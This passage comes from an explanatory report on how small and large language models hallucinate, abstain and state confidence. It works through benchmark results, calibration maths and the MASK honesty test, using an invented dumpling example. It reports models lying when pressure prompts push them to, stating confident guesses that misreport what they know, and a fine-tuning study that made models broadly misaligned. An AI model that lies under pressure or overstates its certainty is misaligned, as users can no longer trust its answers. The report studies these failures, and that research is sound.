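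| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 87% | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |

The larger model hallucinates less in both families. The gap between the full GPT-5 and nano is widest in legal cases, and the gap between Opus and Haiku is widest in coding, where Opus's rate is less than half of Haiku's. Opus's rate is only ten points lower than Haiku's on medical guidelines and nine points lower on research questions. Web search helped far more than size in those two domains, cutting Opus's rate on medical guidelines from 86% to 29%, but it didn't help with coding.

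Haiku declined 82% of Epoch's short questions without being instructed to, but its average of 80% on longer conversations shows that this caution doesn't keep it from inventing things there. The two rates are different fractions and can't be compared directly. A tester who cares about longer answers, such as recipes, should ask for those as well as for short facts, such as single ingredients.

### What a larger model still doesn't know

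The conditional rate covers only the questions that a model gets wrong, and a larger model gets different questions wrong. This difference alone can raise the larger model's rate, even if its judgement is as good as a smaller model's.

The table compares two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions about dishes. Some of the questions a model misses concern dishes absent from its training data, and it declines to answer 90% of those. The others concern dishes for which the training data included only the name or several similar dumplings, and it declines only 10% of those. These percentages are the same for both models.

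| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 60 |
| Missed, unfamiliar dish | 50 (5 wrong) | 10 (1 wrong) |
| Missed, half-known dish | 30 (27 wrong) | 30 (27 wrong) |
| Error rate | 32% | 28% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 32 / 80 = 40% | 28 / 40 = 70% |

The large model gives fewer false answers overall, but it gives them at a much higher rate on the dishes it hasn't learned. Its willingness to guess is the same. The rate is higher because the model has learned most of the dishes that it would have easily declined, and the remaining ones look familiar.

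Real models probably resemble this to some extent. Calderon and colleagues found that as models grow, a larger share of their errors concern facts they have stored but can't recall. If a model's signal for abstaining responds to unfamiliar names, as some evidence from inside models suggests, it will be weakest on these questions, because the name of a dish the model has stored something about is already somewhat familiar. This link is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it across model sizes.

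*HalluLens* makes a related argument using invented businesses and events, set in places that books mention rarely, fairly often or very often. It argues that models should do worst in the middle group, where they have enough information to produce an answer but not enough to make it reliable. But the same passage reports that false acceptance was lowest in that group. Either the result or the explanation must be reversed, so the passage can't count as support.

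The GPT-5 results can't be explained only by the two models missing different questions. The full model was wrong on 40% of all questions and mini on 26%. If the full model correctly answered every question that mini did, then on at least 14 questions in every 100 it gave a wrong answer where mini declined. Partial knowledge may have led the full model to answer those questions wrongly, or OpenAI may have trained it to answer more readily. Results from the previous generation favour training as the explanation. o3 and the smaller o4-mini both answered practically everything, which makes it hard to attribute the 47-point gap in abstention that appeared one generation later to size.

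### Impossible requests and plausible ones

Programming provides the clearest evidence of which gaps larger models are better at recognising. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models, from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, 270 impossible coding requests. Some were for programs that would break a known mathematical limit, such as one that counts the exact number of different items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others were for a package (a published bundle of code) that didn't exist but had a believable name. Each model also got 91 similar requests that it could fulfil.

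The table shows how often models wrote code with no basis in reality.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibility | Plausible but nonexistent thing | Nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising when something was impossible, but only somewhat better at recognising when something did not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, invented instructions for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. The gap between the two kinds of question makes sense because a model with more storage is more likely to have learned a mathematical limit, but no text states that a particular package was never published. The model would have to detect that the package name is unfamiliar, which is difficult when the name is made of familiar parts.

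Models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but they made up details for 94% of the correctly spelled JavaScript packages that didn't exist. An invented dish, such as a dumpling, poses the same problem, which is another reason not to invent dishes by misspelling real ones.

All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026, so some of the improvement may come from newer training rather than size. Dasu and colleagues consider the two gpt-oss models the cleanest comparison, and both have an overall rate of 46%. However, these models use only 3.6 and 5.1 billion of their parameters for any one token, so they may be closer in effective size than in total parameters. The results also include another pair from one family and year, Qwen2.5-Coder, whose rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

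Across the whole test, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%. These shares depend on the mix of requests, and the request would explain less if the test contained only invented packages. The wording still had a sizeable effect, with models fabricating code 64% of the time when the request was for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language.

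The three models that fabricated least attached a caveat to 29% of their fabrications, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. These figures are approximate because the judge and the human labels agreed on only 67% of these finer categories.

Model size was also an unreliable guide in Jung and Gonen's test of general knowledge, so someone choosing between two sizes of one model should run both on the same questions and compare how often each declines on those that neither answered correctly. Because both models are then judged on the same missed questions, any difference in how often they decline comes from the models rather than the difficulty of the questions.

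## Whether a small model's stated confidence can be trusted

A small model that rarely declines a question might still be useful if it stated its confidence in each answer. A program could then show an answer given at 95% and withhold one given at 60%. This works only if stated confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers, and with small models it is often barely lower.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

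The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number, either with the answer or in a second message. This works with any model that produces text, but small models tend to give the same few high numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B gave ceiling-level confidence on 97.7% of its test questions and got 57% of them right. The AUROC of those numbers for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.554, close to chance.

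Asking a model to state its confidence in words may work better than asking for a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain scenarios when it answered on a numerical scale, but in only 14% when it answered in words. This result is for a single model, and unprompted hedges are also a weak sign of error.

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities doesn't have to rely on what the model writes about itself. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use the probabilities of the 100 likeliest tokens at the start of the answer:

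confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

H is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The confidence is close to 1 if nearly all the probability is on "Nettles", and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. In another method, P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct, with A for yes and B for no. The confidence is then p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Measuring agreement between answers takes more computing because the tester has to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies. The tester then groups the answers by meaning. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measures the disagreement as −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the share of answers in each group. Ten replies of "spinach" score 0. Six of "spinach", three of "nettles" and one of "chard" score about 1.3.

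Gabriel and Wang compared these signals on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| Agreement with ten further answers | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.875 | 0.764 |

The models got only 24% of the PopQA questions right, so the high scores there look promising for specialist facts. But as in the CASAL experiment, the type of question may explain part of the result, so a test only about dumpling fillings would probably give lower scores.

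Agreement between replies also fails as a signal when a model repeats the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that 6 of the 17 wrong answers from two models had unanimous support from three further replies. Stated confidence did much better than agreement (AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.78), the reverse of what Gabriel and Wang found. Seventeen errors are too few for a firm conclusion, and these models got over 90% of the questions right, so their results are a poor guide to how a small model handles obscure questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

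Some evidence suggests that small models rank their answers by likely correctness about as well as large ones. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared Ministral 3 3B with GPT-4.1, among other models. On medical exam questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.65 for Ministral and 0.64 for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 answered twice as many questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, GPT-4.1 was clearly ahead, 0.71 to 0.57. The paper also claims that this ability doesn't depend on size, but it bases this on the best of nine methods for each model and dataset, chosen on the same questions, which inflates every model's score. Still, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except for Claude models.

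### Good calibration without useful confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far confidence is from accuracy. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers about dumplings:

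| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 20 | 50% | 8 (40%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 12 (40%) | 30 points | 9.0 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 95% | 25 (50%) | 45 points | 22.5 |

The last column adds up to 33.5 points, so the ECE is 0.335.

This model gets 45 of the 100 answers right. If it had stated 45% confidence in every answer, all of them would fall into one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE would be 0. But "nettles" and "spinach" would have the same confidence, the AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. Users can therefore learn from a low ECE how often to expect errors, but not which answers to doubt.

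### What recalibration can and can't repair

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether a correction could make stated numbers from small models usable. The eleven models came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each gave an answer letter and a confidence for 2,288 multiple-choice questions, which makes 25,168 predictions in total. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA. (In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the first option was always the right one, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model.)

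The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), but only because they were more accurate, as stated confidence hardly changed with model size.

To correct the numbers, Shen set aside 200 questions from each test and fitted rules that convert a stated confidence c into a corrected one. Two of the rules were:

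- temperature scaling: corrected c = σ(logit(c) / T)
- Platt scaling: corrected c = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ is the function that reverses it. The fitting chooses T, or a and b.

Shen proves that a correction doesn't change the ranking of answers if higher confidences stay higher after it. For example, suppose a correction lowers 95% to 60% and 90% to 45%. A threshold of 50% then passes exactly the answers that a threshold of 93% passed before. The corrected confidences are better calibrated, but the AUROC stays the same, and so does the number of errors for any given number of answers passed. Temperature scaling always preserves the ranking, and Platt scaling did so for every model here.

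Temperature scaling also fails whenever a model states more than 50% for every answer but gets fewer than half of them right. For example, a stated confidence of 90% has a logit of 2.2. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 75%, a temperature of 10 to 55%, and a temperature of 100 to 50.5%. No temperature lowers it below 50%, because dividing a positive logit by a positive temperature leaves it positive. So if the model's accuracy is 25%, the ECE can't fall below 0.25. Platt scaling avoids this because b can shift every logit below zero.

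| Model and test | Right | ECE as stated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 26% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC | 73% | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 51% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 79% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

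Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test reached this floor. Shen reports that all eight were within one percentage point of it, but the published accuracies imply gaps of up to three points.

Gemma 3 1B is a real example of the model that attaches "45%" to every answer. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The correction must have given nearly every answer a confidence of about 26%, the model's overall accuracy. Even Gemma 3 12B, which got 89% of the science questions right, stated almost no more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

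### Turning 200 questions into a guarantee

Shen then asked whether any threshold could keep the error rate below a chosen limit among the answers a model passes on, with a person handling the rest. A low error rate on a sample isn't enough, because it might be luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for luck by giving an upper limit on the true error rate:

upper limit = BetaInv(0.95; k + 1, n − k)

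Here n is the number of answers above the threshold and k is the number of errors among them. BetaInv is a standard function in statistics software and spreadsheets. The limit holds with 95% confidence if later questions come from the same source as the sample.

A tester needs 29 answers without an error to claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of n right answers in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 answers and 4.7% for 29. A single error raises the requirement to 46 answers, and two raise it to 61.

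These figures assume that the tester fixed the threshold in advance. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best has 20 chances to get a good result by luck. Shen corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, a tester would need 57 answers without an error.

Only three combinations qualified at a limit of 20%:

| Model and test | Questions answered | Errors among them |
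|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the two ARC cases, the models qualified mostly because they were accurate enough to answer nearly every question. The threshold filtered out many answers only on TruthfulQA.

No model qualified at 10%, not even Qwen 2.5 14B on ARC, where its error rate was 8.1%. With 16 errors in 200 questions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 12%, before any correction for multiple thresholds. Qwen might have qualified with a larger sample. Sample size may also explain why Gemma 3 12B didn't qualify even at 20%, although it got 89% of the ARC test questions right. A few extra errors among its 200 calibration questions would be enough to keep it from qualifying.

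### Faults in the measurement

Some alarming confidence figures are caused by the test rather than the model. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) looked for such testing faults by evaluating open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt.

One fault is that papers use the same name for two different measures of confidence based on token probabilities in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives 30% to "A", 10% to "B" and 60% to "The", which would begin a sentence. Its confidence in A is 30% if the tester uses the raw probability, or 75% if the tester counts only the answer letters (30 / 40). Switching between the two measures changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on a sentiment test, where the ECE went from 0.891 to 0.066.

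A program can also fail to extract the stated confidence from a model's replies. With one paraphrase of the prompt, it could extract a confidence from fewer than 1% of Mistral 7B's replies on two of the benchmarks and about 5% on a third, but with most other wordings it could do so for the large majority. Averaging over all the wordings would hide this failure and leave out the unreadable replies without any notice.

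The grading program can cause an even larger error. Karmakar and Chatterjee's default program read only the first character of each reply. When a prompt asked for reasoning first, replies began with words such as "Let" or "Looking", and measured accuracy on ARC fell from about 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

Models are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On the sentiment test, the best and worst wordings differed by 8 points of accuracy for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral 7B, which is nearly twice the size. Across ten models, size predicted this sensitivity poorly. Stated confidence also varies with wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers with equivalent prompts, stated confidence crossed a threshold of 80% for 4–9% of the answers.

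These faults don't fully account for small models' overconfidence. After excluding the prompts that produced too few readable numbers, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that all five of their main models overstated their confidence by 60 to 78 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for every model, though not always well calibrated. Using them reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.625 to 0.085 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 0.783 to 0.497 for Gemma 3 4B. On the easier benchmarks, neither stated confidence nor token probabilities were consistently better.

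### More overconfidence on harder questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on difficulty in eleven models, most of them large. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. On easy science and reading questions they were mostly underconfident, except for Llama 3.1 8B.

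The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone, since separate tests also differ in other ways. It gives a model an American's sex and current age, then asks it to guess the age at which that person will die and to state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true chance.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True chance |
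|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and vanity isn't needed to explain it. A model that states 80% confidence for every question will show the same pattern. The study's figures suggest that its small models came close to stating the same confidence for everything. If a model's confidence never changed, its overconfidence would rise by about 1 point for each point the task got harder. The rise was 0.94 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.00 for Claude 3 Haiku. It averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models, so some models do lower their confidence when a question is hard.

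The study left out 54 replies in which a model wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the study plan had no rule for scoring them. They are too few to change the averages, but someone studying hedging would want to keep them.

In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 37 points on standard tasks to 53 on hard tasks for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 36 to 52 for Phi-4 14B.

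### Why a specialised domain needs its own threshold

Most questions about village dishes are hard for a small model, so a threshold that works on general questions will probably let too many errors through. This would happen even if the confidence signal worked equally well on both. Suppose a threshold passes 80% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones:

| 100 questions each | Right | Wrong | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Errors among those passed |
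|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 20 | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| Village dishes | 30 | 70 | 24 | 14 | 37% |

The threshold separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both rows. The error rate rises because there are many more wrong answers to begin with, so more of them pass the threshold.

In practice, stated confidence may also become less reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia in English, the same trivia in Marathi, and questions about local matters in Marathi. For GPT-5.4, translation barely changed the ECE (0.195 to 0.205), but the local questions raised it to 0.421. Claude's rose from 0.122 to 0.378. On the local questions, the AUROCs were only 0.521 and 0.558. Neither model is small, so small size can't be the only reason stated confidence fails on local knowledge. Small models do no better. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports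 ECEs above 0.6 on Korean facts for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, even though both specialise in Korean.

Several experiments have tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another. Shen chose thresholds on ARC to keep the error rate within 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, with error rates from 21% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 51% for Gemma 3 4B. Fitting a new temperature on TruthfulQA lowered Gemma 3 12B's error rate from 33% to 21%, but Llama 3.1 8B's stayed at about 50% because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. TruthfulQA is designed to elicit errors, so these results may be worse than those on a specialised domain.

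Moon's experiment is closer to the case of rare facts. Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied the resulting threshold to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a required confidence of 75%, the threshold scored worse than just adding the line that lets models reply "I abstain". When Moon calibrated on the evaluation questions themselves, the threshold clearly beat that line at a required confidence of 50%.

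A confidence threshold set on hard questions can make a model decline too many easier ones. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on MMLU-Pro for a 10% error limit and applied them to ARC, which is easier. Llama 3.1 8B answered 29% of the ARC questions, compared with 70% when the threshold was set on ARC itself. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B answered none.

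A threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the questions come from the same source. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3 4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced this to zero. A food test that already separates well-known dishes from rare ones could also use separate thresholds, although there may be no threshold that meets the limit for the rare dishes.

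Some evidence suggests that calibration work on one kind of question partly carries over to others. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics to state calibrated confidence also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, although it answered very few of the questions correctly. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that an internal signal of unanswerable questions worked across datasets, but that the best threshold differed for each. A tester might therefore reuse a signal found on general questions, but should reset the threshold for the specialised domain.

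Salem and colleagues also measured how many questions from the new domain that takes. With Llama 3.1 8B on ARC and a 10% limit, the share of questions it could answer rose with the number of ARC questions used to set the threshold:

| ARC questions used | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share it could answer | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

Twenty-five questions are too few to support a guarantee like this, because even 25 answers without an error only show that the error rate is below about 11%. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* sets its thresholds with 15 questions per dataset, which may be enough for deciding when to consult a larger model but not for such a guarantee.

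The threshold also depends on the prompt and the answer key. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3 4B to a prompt that asked for reasoning, the error rate among answers that passed the threshold rose from 7% to 20% until they set a new one. Mistakes in the answer key have a safer effect, making the procedure more cautious. With 5% of the grades flipped, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 57%. Answer keys for food questions are prone to such mistakes because cooks often disagree about what belongs in a dish.

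Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of the ARC questions right, but a model would probably get fewer right on obscure dishes, so that test would need far more questions. If the tester has already chosen a confidence threshold using other dishes, showing that fewer than 10% of the answers above it are wrong takes at least 29 right answers above the threshold and no wrong ones. A model that gets 30% of the dishes right would need about 97 new dishes to reach that number, even if every right answer had a higher confidence than every wrong one. Shen measured AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.65 for stated confidence numbers. At that level, a few wrong answers would almost certainly be among the most confident, and no realistic number of dishes would be enough.

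## Whether these rates measure honesty

When a model answers that the nettle dumpling contains spinach, the sentence is false, but any of these could lie behind it:

- The model has learned that the filling is spinach, perhaps from a mistaken web page.
- The model has learned nothing definite about the filling, and "spinach" is its best guess.
- The model represents the filling as nettles and answers "spinach" anyway.

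Only the last of these three is a lie in the ordinary sense, but error rates and conditional hallucination rates count them all alike. A lie is the least likely explanation for a wrong answer to a plain question about dinner, because the model has no obvious reason to tell one, but it can't be ruled out for every question. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied harmful intent. A question about which wild plants are poisonous might have a similar effect.

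### Whether an unmarked guess is dishonest

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of lying, in which the speaker believes a statement is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. A best guess doesn't meet the first condition, because the model has no belief about the filling for "spinach" that its answer could contradict.

One argument for still calling an overconfident guess dishonest is that it misleads people about how much the model knows. An unhedged "spinach" does this, and so does an unhedged "nettles" that was a lucky guess, even though a grader would mark it right. Some definitions of honesty cover this. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company includes calibration in honesty, which means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence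 is low.

A model can conceal doubt only if it has some usable sign of doubt. Gemma 3 1B stated almost the same confidence in its right and wrong answers, so it may have had little to conceal. A model also shouldn't be faulted for leaving out a warning when the person writing the prompt asks for a best guess, or for the answer and nothing else.

"Dishonest" seems a fair word for an answer when the model has a usable sign that it doesn't know, has room to say so, and still answers without hedging. Some models form signals of doubt and then override them. Their answers might qualify if these signals also occur for specialist facts. "Misreport" is safer for other cases because it means only that the reply overstates what the model knows.

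### Asking what the model believes first

MASK, the test that Ren and colleagues built, separates honesty from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, each based on a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Most examples work like this:

1. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes/no proposition, they also ask two related questions. The model counts as having a belief only if its answers are consistent.
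2. In a separate conversation, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement.
3. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. If the claim made under pressure differs from the belief, it counts as a lie. Accuracy depends only on whether the belief is true.

For the dumpling, the related question might be whether cooks need gloves to gather the filling. The pressure prompt might be a request to write a label for a shop whose owner wants customers to think the dumplings contain spinach. A model that gives "nettles" as its neutral answer every time and then writes "spinach" on the label has lied. If its neutral answers vary, it has no belief by this test, so nothing it writes on the label can count as a lie. MASK therefore leaves out guesses given without any sign of uncertainty, which are the main concern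 in a test of specialist facts.

Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score, which is 100% minus the share of lies, tended to fall (a rank correlation of −0.60). The full results suggest why the second correlation should be interpreted with caution. The "neither" column covers replies that evaded the issue and cases where the model had no consistent belief. That column and the last one are calculated from the published figures.

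| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy | Lies as a share of honest and lying replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16% | 15% | 69% | 21% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 39% | 32% | 52% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27% | 48% | 26% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23% | 49% | 28% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 24% | 58% | 62% | 56% |
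| Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 44% | 29% | 74% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 28% | 50% | 72% | 56% |

Llama 3.2 1B has an honesty score of 87%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model. But it was explicitly honest in only 14% of cases. Its score is high because it mostly had no consistent belief or made no clear claim.

The last column removes that advantage, and the gap between model sizes shrinks. Even the 49% for the smallest models may not represent lying. If a model's claims under pressure had nothing to do with its beliefs, they would contradict a yes/no belief about half the time.

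When Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model held no belief, the negative correlation between scale and honesty became weaker. It disappeared under a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The results support the claim that larger models were no more honest, but they are weaker evidence that larger models were less honest.

The choice of examples may also have made the smallest models look relatively honest. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the test, contributors wrote the pressure prompts to work against particular models, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. None of the targeted models whose sizes are public has fewer than 8 billion parameters.

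### Later results on MASK

By 2025, the top model on the leaderboard avoided lying in about 96% of cases. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, compared the leaderboard with general ability tests and found that more capable models tended to lie less. The correlation was 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, though the latter could be due to chance. The post also criticises the honesty score for rewarding evasion and inconsistent beliefs, and Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score.

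This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because leaderboard capability reflects newer training as well as size. Honesty scores can change a lot while size stays fixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% with extended reasoning and 72% without. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by altering the model's internal activity. Ren and colleagues found that this model didn't lie in 55% of cases but was explicitly honest in only 25%. The 53.6% starting score is much closer to the first figure, so it may count evasive answers as honest, and some of the gain may come from more evasion.

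Newer models don't always score better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. On factual questions without search, the model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right and more wrong answers.

A model can be honest under pressure and still be quick to guess. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models and reports high scores for both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In OpenAI's SimpleQA tests, however, GPT-5 was far more likely than GPT-5-mini to give a false answer instead of declining. Testers can't tell from a small model's MASK score whether it will make up an answer.

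Individual MASK labels can also be disputed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a judge model that read whole conversations often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. The paper considers this less of a problem for comparing models than for identifying particular lies. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a borderline case in which Gemma 2 2B continued a user's draft claiming that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. MASK's judge recorded no commitment to the claim, while the detector under test counted it as an assertion. The same ambiguity would arise in a food test if a user asked a model to finish a blog post about spinach dumplings.

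### Training a model to contradict what it knows

Whether a model recognises a falsehood may matter for more than how we label the error. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models to give confident wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, sports rules and cooking. The cooking questions asked for answers such as converted units, scaled quantities and cooking times. Each question included the quantities needed, so the set tested ordinary kitchen knowledge rather than knowledge of obscure dishes.

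The model wrote the wrong answers under an instruction not to hedge, then rewrote them three times to make them worse. A judge rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the answers into five levels. In one trivia example, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B separately on each level, and on correct answers as a control. They then asked each resulting model unrelated questions and measured the share of replies that a judge considered misaligned, meaning roughly that they showed harmful aims or attitudes.

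In mathematics, the share rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four domains, it correlated with how strongly the original model had disbelieved the training answers. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of unrelated questions and above 0.7 on another. Each domain has only a few data points, so the agreement between domains is more convincing than any single correlation. The models kept most of their general knowledge, so simple damage is an unlikely cause. The researchers also repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 4 31B.

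After training, the model gave wrong answers to open questions but still assigned more probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest this inconsistency causes the misalignment. But the answers a model assigns the least probability to are also the most absurd, and training on absurd answers might be harmful for other reasons.

Their second experiment partly addresses this problem by keeping the false claim the same. It used 12 facts that the original model held, including the result of the Brexit referendum. For one set of training answers, the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won. For another, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won and told the model that it knew this to be true. Each set had a matched control that asserted the true result.

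Models trained on the true versions gave concerning answers at about the same rate as the original model. The "answer incorrectly" version caused more misalignment than the "coherent world" version for at least 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained to answer incorrectly, misalignment correlated at 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the true fact, as measured by a classifier applied to its internal activity. On the second set of unrelated questions, the correlation was 0.77.

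This is fairly good evidence that stating something that contradicts a belief differs from adopting a false belief, even if the sentences match. It isn't conclusive, because 12 facts is a small sample and the two kinds of training answer differed enough in wording that a simple word-counting program could tell them apart 89% of the time.

The researchers did not test guessing, since they dropped every fact the original model did not know. All of those facts were events after its training data ended. Answers about obscure dishes would belong with the dropped facts. Becker and colleagues found that training on unknown claims makes a small model abstain less, but nobody seems to have checked whether it also causes misalignment of this kind. To test this, one could train copies of the same model on equally plausible false fillings, some for famous dumplings and some for dumplings it had never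 learned about.

### Comparing sizes at matched knowledge

A larger model may make fewer errors only because it knows more. To find out whether it is also more candid, a tester can first ask each model about every dish several times, in different wordings, with guessing encouraged. This sorts the dishes into those with a consistent right answer, a consistent wrong answer and no consistent answer. The main test, with the neutral prompt, then shows how the model responds to dishes in each group.

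Here is a made-up example with 160 dishes:
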